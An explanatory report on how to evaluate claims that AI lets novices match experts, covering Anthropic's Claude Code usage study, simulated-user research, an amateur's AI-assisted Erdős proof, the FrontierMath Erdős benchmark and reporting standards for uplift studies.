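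Neither usage records nor simulated users can replace trials with real novices yet. Usage records have no comparison group working without the model, and they don't show why some users do better than others. Simulated users tend to know more and cooperate more than real people do.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's June 2026 study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. It leaves out automated use and use through other companies' programming software.

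Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The criteria were how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. No researcher read the transcripts, to protect privacy.

The model also judged whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Anthropic set aside the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged it a success and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to a project's code) or the user saying the result worked.

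| Outcome | Users rated novice | Users rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

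"Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. Claude also did more per message for users who knew more, typically taking about five actions and producing 600 words of output for a novice, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

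### One study, two headlines

The study also compared occupations, which the model inferred from clues such as the documents a person was working on. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, the gap was five points for verified success and only one point for at least partial success (89% against 88%). The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group.

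The data fit both the claim that a coding background hardly matters and the claim that expertise doubles the success rate, because the two claims are about different kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's expert accountant, for example, had never used Python. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division of labour would suit someone who knows the subject but not how to code.

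Some arithmetic shows how the two results fit together. Suppose novice-rated sessions succeed 15% of the time and all others 31%, whatever the user's job. If 20% of software workers' sessions are novice-rated, compared with 40% of other people's, the overall success rates are:

- software workers: 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 28%
- everyone else: 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 31% ≈ 25%

Novice-rated sessions are twice as common outside software in this example, but the occupations still differ by only about three points.

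Neither headline shows that people who know nothing about a task perform as well as people who know about it. The first doesn't show that people who can't program perform as well as programmers, because the non-software workers include physicists and financial analysts, many of whom have written code for years.

### How 15% against 91% came about

Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Anthropic's 400,000-Session Study Actually Tells Engineering Teams About Expertise* reports a much larger gap, with experts succeeding about 91% of the time and novices about 15%. Both numbers appear in Anthropic's study, but the 91% is the rate of at least partial success, while the 15% is the rate of verified success.

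On either measure alone, the gap between novices and people rated intermediate or above is 13 to 18 points. Mixing the measures raises the gap to 76 points and makes experts look six times as successful as novices. Tech Jacks Solutions does say it hadn't confirmed the figures and that the gap between intermediate and expert users is modest.

The article also misreads the phrase "on average". Anthropic wrote that every major occupation succeeds at coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers "on average", meaning across all the sessions it counted. The article takes this to mean "average tasks", such as routine scripts, and says the finding excludes system architecture and security work, an exclusion Anthropic did not make. A companion piece from Tech Jacks Solutions repeats the mismatched percentages alongside the other headline, that "non-coders" succeed nearly as often as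 engineers.

### Does expertise explain the difference?

With so many sessions, the gap between novices and others is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a large sample doesn't correct a bias that affects every session in the same way.

The most serious problem is that the model read expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may have to correct the user more often, and the user may look less competent. Suppose that expertise made no difference at all and 28% of all sessions succeeded. If the model labelled the user a novice in 10% of the successful sessions and 22% of the others, the success rates would be:

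- novice-rated sessions: 0.28 × 0.10 / (0.28 × 0.10 + 0.72 × 0.22) ≈ 15%
- other sessions: 0.28 × 0.90 / (0.28 × 0.90 + 0.72 × 0.78) ≈ 31%

These rates are very close to Anthropic's, though there is no evidence that the ratings were this biased. A good test for this bias would be to rate expertise from the user's first message alone, before anything had gone right or wrong.

The measure of verified success may also favour experts. An experienced user is more likely to run tests and save changes in a way that leaves a record. A novice whose script works may not count as a verified success if they close the window without saying so. Anthropic raises a similar possibility about managers, who had the highest verified success rate of any occupation, perhaps because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

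People also chose their own tasks, so novices may have done worse only because they attempted different work. Anthropic reduced this risk by comparing sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, from users in the same broad kind of occupation (software or not). But two tasks worth the same on a freelance marketplace can differ a lot in difficulty, and Anthropic calls its price estimates coarse.

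The listed controls don't include prompting skill or experience with Claude Code either. Comparing the same person's sessions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects could separate these from domain expertise, since the person's general ability would be much the same in both.

The results for troubled sessions are particularly hard to interpret. Experts ran into trouble less often, and the average value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Experts may therefore have been stuck on harder problems, in which case their better recovery rate understates their advantage.

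Expertise probably helps, because the gap appears on both measures of success and remains after applying the controls. The gap is also consistent with experiments in which novices left information out of their prompts. The size of the effect is much less certain.

Everyone in the study had the model, so even a perfect estimate would measure only how much expertise helps people who use it, not how much the model helps novices. Novices who succeed 15% of the time with Claude Code might have succeeded 14% of the time without it, or never, and we can't tell which from usage records.

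### Checking the records against people and code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on this kind of research. The team collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, and linked the sessions to the code that people eventually saved. Two researchers rated a sample by hand so that the team could test how well models rated sessions.

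Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Anthropic used, was the best of those tested at rating success. Its agreement with the human ratings was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The two human raters' agreement with each other was only 0.50, which shows that success is hard to judge from a transcript.

The same model was the worst of 11 at classifying users as an "expert nitpicker", a "vague requester", a "mind changer" or none of these. It matched the human label 46% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model, and the two people agreed with each other 79% of the time. Anthropic rates expertise using different categories, and its instructions may work better, but this result is still a reason to check its ratings against people's judgements. Anthropic says its ratings agree with a stronger model's in most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake.

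Other ratings from transcripts are also rough. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a model estimate how long work would have taken without AI. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates. This is accurate enough to distinguish an hour's work from a week's, but not to detect a 20% difference between two groups.

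Baumann and colleagues could also see whether people kept the code, which Anthropic couldn't. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, people kept 65% of its output, but they may have been checking it less. A security scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in those commits, compared with 0.12 in commits where people wrote all the code. A session that ends in a commit can therefore look like a verified success while leaving a security hole that the user hasn't noticed.

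People who gave up may be missing from the data too. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73 on a 100-point scale. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 59 if another 20% of all sessions had ended in failure without being recorded. No such correction is possible for people who assumed they couldn't do the task and so never opened the tool. Those who did try may be more capable or confident than novices in general.

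### How researchers build a simulated user

Simulated users avoid some of these problems, because researchers choose the task and can give every model the same user. Researchers usually tell one model to play a user with a particular identity, goal and knowledge, then have it talk to the model under test. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, works this way.

The model playing the user was trained to be a helpful assistant, and it often still acts like one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) set up conversations in which a simulated user asks a quiz question and the assistant says it isn't sure, then asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time.

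They instead trained a small model to write users' messages. They took about 384,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted without giving the details. The model, UserLM-8b, learned to predict the user's next message, and when the user would leave, from that summary and the conversation so far. UserLM-8b offered an answer in only 6% of the quiz conversations.

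GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. They may be right, but no real people did these tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what real users would get. A simulator can also lower the score by writing confused messages.

### Simulated customers and real ones

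In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 participants play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 user simulators and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job too easy. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator would give a full name, email address, order number and order date. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators were also less likely than people to blame the agent when something went wrong.

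By contrast, the agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, UserLM-8b scored 62 and the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. So a simulator that makes a test harder doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

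In a small test, Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by rewriting one simulator's instructions so that it would behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67% to 76%. A developer could therefore appear to improve an agent just by switching simulators.

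They then gave people 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks the agent always failed in simulation to tasks it always completed, so its simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. With American participants, its success rate averaged 45%. The overall averages were close, but at individual levels the simulated and real rates differed by about 15 points on average. On the tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with real people 31% of the time.

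Some of that mismatch is probably luck. The researchers ran each task only five times to set its level, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time. More runs would have sorted the tasks more reliably.

The simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than the real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. The user alone caused 62% of the failures with real people and 40% of those with simulated users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping users avoid their own.

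Simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Among Americans, the average mismatch was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

Both studies tested ordinary customers, who don't need special knowledge to return a pair of shoes, and their instructions told them what they wanted. A novice in law or medicine may not know which facts matter, so a simulator that supplies every detail unprompted could be even less realistic in those fields. In the Oxford medical trial, for example, simulated patients did far better than real people.

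### Playing someone who doesn't know

It is hard for a model to act as though it doesn't know something. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) analysed 3,339 messages from simulated learners in conversation with human teachers. It uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated learner says or does something that its supposed level of knowledge should rule out.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using more than 71,000 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11. In the half of the data used for comparison, the pupils were right 68.7% of the time. Six models told to answer like a typical pupil, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The spread of the pupils' scores was closer to that of random guessing than to that of any model.

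A simulated novice that scores 97% without help would ruin a test of uplift, because even a perfect assistant could add only three percentage points. A useful simulated novice has to fail at the tasks that real novices fail at, and improve only when the assistant supplies what was missing.

Balog and Bakken got closer by limiting what the simulated pupil could remember. The model read a text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from those notes without the text. The best model's average score was within about three points of the real pupils'.

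But the simulated pupils still struggled with different questions than real pupils did. Across questions, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was about 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of real pupils. In another version, where the model saw the question before choosing two facts to remember, the correlation rose to about 0.45 at best, but the simulated pupils' average was then more than 20 points too high.

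Matching the average is easier. The researchers could do it exactly by changing correct answers to wrong ones at random, but they learned almost nothing from this about which questions children find hard.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes another idea, in which a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know each fact. If the estimate is 20%, the simulated user may use that fact only 20% of the time. This could make a simulated novice's ignorance more believable if the estimates are accurate.

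### Where simulation has worked better

*HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. It describes a student in the third person and asks a model to predict what that student will do next, instead of telling the model to be the student. The model can then use the correct solution to work out where the student is likely to go wrong, rather than having to respond as if it didn't have that solution.

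On three sets of real students' answers, the distance between the distributions of simulated and real scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with the best competing method. The predictions also recovered the ranking of individual students. But the students were answering set questions, and it is much harder to predict how a novice would describe a legal problem to a chatbot, react to its advice and decide whether to trust it.

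Giving simulators details about the user may also help in conversations. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which simulators with user profiles better matched people's ratings of AI assistants. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some of the groups that simulation had represented worst.

Simulated participants are already useful for rehearsing a trial. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a published study into a program and runs it with language models in place of people. Twelve social scientists tried it and saw value in testing a procedure before recruiting anyone. A rehearsal can reveal contradictory instructions or software that loses answers. Both the developers and the social scientists said that the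 simulated results could not replace evidence from people.

### Combining simulators with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank in the same order both times, researchers can put more trust in the simulated comparison. To support a claim about novices, the smaller test would have to use novices.

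Simulation can also reduce the number of tasks that people have to do, if it correctly predicts which ones are hard. Suppose researchers want to know novices' average score across thousands of tasks. They run the simulator on all of them and test people on a random sample. If the sample turns out to be unusually easy for the simulator, they adjust the people's average downwards. At best, this reduces the number of tasks they need to test with people to the following fraction:

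1 − r²

Here r is the correlation between simulated and human scores across tasks. With a correlation of 0.30, from Balog and Bakken's most realistic average scores, people would have to do 91% as many tasks. With 0.90, the correlation between the two groups of real pupils, they would have to do 19% as many.

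## What must be reported before a claim that expertise is no longer needed can be checked?

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve and received a proof. The problem, one of more than a thousand posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. In 1966, he and two colleagues conjectured that a set containing only very large numbers can't score much more than 1. The best earlier result put the limit at about 1.4. The new proof lowers it to 1, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow.

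Stories about non-experts succeeding with AI are probably the most persuasive evidence that people no longer need expertise, but they are hard to check because they usually leave out who else tried, who helped and how often the same approach failed.

### One prompt and several experts

According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and knew nothing about the problem's history. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes the prompt as the problem statement "without other information".

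A Hacker News reader posted the prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion that pr337h4m started. The prompt also told the model not to search the internet, named the topic as number theory and primitive sets, asked for a full proof or disproof, and suggested twice that the answer might need creative and novel ideas. The model then worked for 80 minutes.

Writing those instructions takes little knowledge of mathematics, but Price had practice at prompting. He and Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT since late 2025, and an AI researcher had bought each of them a Pro subscription.

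Expertise mattered more after the model answered. Price thought the proof looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to solve the problem himself, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. Expertise also helped before Price began, because a mathematician runs the website that lists the problem.

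*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports most of this clearly. It links to the transcript and states which proofs began with an autonomous run of the model and where people supplied the main ideas. The authors, who include Price, wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves. The company Math Inc. also translated a version of the main proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One author works at OpenAI, but because a computer has checked that version, readers don't have to take OpenAI's word for it.

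### How many people had tried?

Nobody knows how many people had given this problem to a model before Price did, or how many other problems he had tried without success. He told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes".

Suppose 1,000 people each give a model one open problem, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a proof. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

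1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A newspaper could then truthfully report that an amateur had solved a famous problem with one prompt, even though a reader who tried the same thing would almost certainly fail.

Luck probably doesn't fully explain this case. Alexeev and colleagues report that a similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved another Erdős conjecture in the same area, and that the company Arb Research used GPT-5.4 to generate several more proofs of the first conjecture. After the story came out, readers of pr337h4m's discussion tried the problem themselves. One got a claimed proof from the newer GPT-5.5 Pro in 17 minutes, while another got nowhere with the free version of ChatGPT. A third had an answer after 20 minutes but said they didn't know enough math to tell whether it worked.

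That person could get an answer from a model just as Price had, but apparently had no Barreto to send it to.

### Two claims from Anthropic

Anthropic has made a similar claim about cybersecurity, writing that non-experts can use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit serious software flaws. Its evidence includes the experience of company engineers with no formal security training, who gave the model a request in the evening and had a complete, working result the next morning.

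The story is plausible, but it doesn't tell us how often this happens. It would fit three successes from five requests or three from 500. The engineers also work at an AI company, so they probably know a lot about software and using models. The type of software matters too, since Schneier expects models to perform best on widely used programs like those in their training data.

Another Anthropic claim led to a public dispute about how much people had contributed. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system with features similar to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) described the agents as working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In Smithsonian magazine, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi,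 2026) reported that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", after researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a DNA database.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, which The Irish Times (2026) reprinted from The New York Times. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

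"High-level direction" could mean telling the agents to look for anything odd in a database. It could also mean telling them which family of enzymes to examine and what kind of pattern to look for, and those choices might be most of the discovery. In the LabBench experiment described earlier, adding one sentence was enough to change each of GPT-6 Astra's five wrong decisions. We would therefore learn far more from the exact instructions given to the 950 agents than from a general description of them.

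Anthropic's scientists are experts. They chose the database and could recognise an interesting result, so even a fully autonomous discovery would not show that novices could have made it.

Outside testing can settle part of such a claim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested proteins that Claude had designed to attach to particular targets, so Anthropic didn't have to judge its own success. But a laboratory test can show only whether a protein binds, not how much expert knowledge went into the prompt.

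### What Tao and Epoch AI find missing

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes the claim that AI can do mathematical research as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. People can argue about this for years without noticing that they are each filling in the "some"s differently. Claims about expertise have the same problem, with two more blanks: "some novices" and "some help from experts".

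Tao also criticises the available evidence, most of which does not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI and the University of Manchester, divide his criticisms into four and add the last item in this list:

- Unreported failures: people announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
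- Undisclosed costs: readers often don't learn how many attempts a result took or how much computing it used.
- Unclear human guidance: skilled users may have steered the model, and they seldom publish their prompts.
- Overlap with earlier literature: part of the solution may already have been in the model's training data.
- No comparison across models: without tests on the same problems, nobody can tell whether a result reflects a better model or only a new attempt.

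In Price's case, readers can check how much human guidance the model received, because anyone can read the transcript. The case gives them little information about unreported failures. How much the result overlaps with earlier work is a matter of judgement, since the model used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had applied to this kind of problem.

Tao also reports that websites that list mathematical problems have received dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to check them, so they may have solved an open problem without being able to tell.

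### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom built a test that avoids most of these faults. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and a program checks the result. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, without human guidance and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

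In the first results, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets:

| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Cost per conjecture solved | about $10,000 | about $44,000 |
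| Cheapest successful attempt | $218 | $47 |

A company that reported only its best attempt could truthfully say that its model had solved an important open problem for $47. Anyone who budgeted on that basis would underestimate the cost by a factor of several hundred. The $47 problem was also unusually easy for the model, which solved it in all six attempts. The model tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures between two and five times each without success.

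The fixed rules also limited what the researchers could count. They had underestimated GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the model had nearly twice the intended budget. It solved a third conjecture during the benchmark run for $405, but they left it out of the score because the cost exceeded the limit. Without a limit fixed in advance, they could easily have reported 4% instead of 3%.

Using open problems prevents the worst form of overlap, because a model can't have memorized a solution that doesn't exist yet. Solving one doesn't show that the model had new ideas, since it may have combined known ones. The protection also fades as the problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI can still compare later models on the problems that were unsolved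 when those models' training ended.

Those 17 solutions also show that a 3% score, which comes from five models given one attempt each and a particular budget, is not the limit of what AI can do. To compare that score with OpenAI's results, readers would need to know how many attempts OpenAI made, how much it spent, and how many results failed later checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites an October report by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI had withdrawn preprints from a release of 722 manuscripts.

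The Lean requirement may also make the score too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. Translating the proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet translated.

First Proof, another project Tao describes, uses human referees instead. Mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never published, and experts grade the models' answers. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The models didn't have to write in Lean, and the problems were probably easier than Bloom's, since the contributors had found short proofs.

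### Why a test without users can't settle the question

Both projects test models on their own, so even a score of 100% would not show that a novice could choose a suitable problem, describe it and recognise a correct solution.

Some of the expert work in FrontierMath Erdős is reusable. Bloom and his colleagues have published the Lean statements and the rest of their software. A novice could, in principle, run a model on one of the 68 conjectures and let the software check the proof. Experts have already made sure that the Lean statements match the original problems, but for a new problem the novice would have to find someone to do that.

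Researchers could turn the benchmark into a trial by giving novices and mathematicians the same problems, model, budget and checking program. The current problems would be too hard for this. If novices succeeded 3% of the time and mathematicians 6%, researchers would need about 750 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $300 per attempt, the trial would cost about $450,000, not counting anyone's pay. Researchers would learn much more for the same money by using problems that the model solves about half the time.

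### What a reporting standard asks for

Developers often publish a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. It describes how they tested the model, including for dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for these reports, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge and groups its questions under six headings:

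- Threat relevance: which danger the test relates to, and which results would confirm it or rule it out.
- Test construction and grading: how many questions there were, and who or what graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to get its best performance.
- Model performance: average and best results, the number of runs and the margin of error.
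- Baseline: who the human comparison group were, how researchers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's.
- Interpretation: what the developer concludes, what evidence would prove it wrong, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

Developers following the standard also report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before releasing the model. Someone with only two days might easily miss a problem with the test.

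STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks. The reporting would still be useful, because readers would have the information they need to find the test's flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues' main checklist covers only benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. Many of the benchmark questions also apply to these studies, particularly those about recruitment and comparison groups. But a report on a study of novices also has to cover matters that don't arise in a benchmark, such as how many participants gave up and whether they knew when their work was wrong.

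Existing model reports have often left out basic details. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan the acquisition of biological weapons. They consider such trials valuable, but warn that they are of limited use if outsiders can't examine the methods. They also cite research showing that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without making clear who the humans were. That description could fit a model that beats first-year students or one that beats professors.

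### A checklist for claims about novices

A claim that people can do a task without expertise should come with this information:

- Users and screening: how many people took part, how researchers found them, and what they knew about both the subject and AI.
- Training: any lessons the participants received, and how much they had practised with the model beforehand.
- Exact instructions: the full prompts, including any that the developer added, and the tools the model could use.
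- Attempts and selection rule: how often each person tried, and how the researchers chose which result to report. Without this, readers can't tell pass@1 from pass@k.
- Help received: who chose the problem, spotted the promising answer, corrected it or rewrote it.
- Comparison groups: similar novices without the model, and experts with it.
- Who judged success: the judges' qualifications, their ties to the developer and whether they knew who had used the model. The novices' own opinions of their work should appear separately.
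- Failures: the number of people who failed or dropped out of each group, along with the raw success counts. Readers can then spot an odds ratio presented as "4.16× more accurate", or a comparison that mixes two measures of success.
- Time and cost: people's working time, the model's running time and the money spent, including on failed attempts.
- Model version and safeguards: the exact model, the dates of the test and whether safety filters were on.
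- Transcripts: the full conversations, or a way for outsiders to examine them.
- Preregistration: the dated plan, with any later changes marked.

What must be reported depends on the claim. To show that something has happened once, a person needs a verified result, a transcript and an account of who helped. To show that it happens often, they also need the number of attempts and failures. A claim that expertise no longer matters requires a comparison with experts who used the same model.

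The table applies the checklist to Price's proof, to Anthropic's story about its engineers, and to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| | Price's proof | Anthropic's engineers | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | One person without advanced training | Engineers without formal security training; number not given | 153 people with little laboratory experience |
| Training | Months of practice with similar problems | Not given | Four hours for everyone |
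| Instructions | Public | Only a general description | A list of goals; participants wrote their own prompts |
| Attempts | One prompt; number of other problems tried unknown | Not given | As many as people wanted in 39 sessions |
| Help | Experts listed the problem and rewrote the proof | Not given | Organisers supplied equipment and materials |
| Comparison | None | None | Novices with only the web; no experts |
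| Judge | Mathematicians, then software | Not given | The research team, from laboratory results |
| Failures | Unknown | Not given | Counted for both groups |
| Time and cost | 80 minutes on a paid plan | One night; cost not given | Up to 156 hours each; $1.9 million in total |
| Model | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview; safeguards not given | Leading mid-2025 models, filters off |
| Transcripts | Public | None with the story | Available for a later reanalysis |
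| Preregistration | None | None mentioned | Main outcome, but not the pooled estimate |

Price, who has no advanced training, got a new and important proof from a model. Experts had already stated the problem, and other experts confirmed the answer afterwards. The result is remarkable, but it doesn't show how often other amateurs would succeed or that Price could have managed without the experts.

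The story about Anthropic's engineers supports much less, mainly because little of it can be checked. Anthropic could improve it a great deal by adding a paragraph with the number of engineers, requests and working results, and could also have security specialists make the same requests. If the specialists got no better results, that would be evidence that expertise adds little to this task, at least for people who already know how to program.

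The laboratory trial meets the checklist best by far. Its main gap is that no experts used the models, so it can measure uplift but not the return to expertise. Its first analysis also contained a serious mistake about how many people had planned the DNA assembly correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct it because the participants' notebooks still existed. Readers could not have found the mistake from a final report alone, even one with every number in the checklist.

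### Checking what can't be published

Some details should stay private. A transcript that shows how to attack a program could help criminals before the program's owners have fixed the flaw. Publishing the questions in a biological weapons test could give dangerous information to people looking for it, and even publishing a high score might draw their attention to the model. Ordinary conversations can contain medical details, trade secrets or unpublished research.

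McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report but give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The report should then include a statement from that reviewer. This seems much better than asking readers to trust the developer. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests as an example of what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products.

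An outside reviewer who states that they "confirmed the results" should also list which records they saw, which ones the developer withheld, what they tested themselves and who paid them. The reviewer should choose which records to examine, since the developer might otherwise hand over only the best ones.

They don't need to read everything. Suppose a company reports 2,000 successful sessions, and a reviewer checks 60 of them at random and finds that all 60 are real successes. If 5% of the reported successes were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

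0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 20 are false. They should also check a sample of the reported failures and confirm that the company hasn't left any sessions out.

Keeping methods secret is rarely a good reason for a developer to withhold basic counts. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to do a task from the number of engineers who tried it and the number who failed. Concern that a high success rate would attract attackers is also a weak reason once the developer has announced that non-experts can succeed.

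The dispute about the CRISPR-like system would suit this kind of review. With the Copenhagen team's permission, a reviewer could compare the team's conversations to the instructions Anthropic gave its agents, and check whether any of the conversations had entered Claude's training data. Neither side would have to publish its research. The reviewer might still not know whether the agents would have found the system with less guidance, but Anthropic could test that by running them again with simpler instructions.

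If evidence must stay secret only until the software is fixed, a developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the evidence file, when it makes its claim. After the fix, the developer releases the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed since the developer made the claim. A hash can't show that the file was complete or accurate, so an outside reviewer should see the file before the developer publishes the hash.
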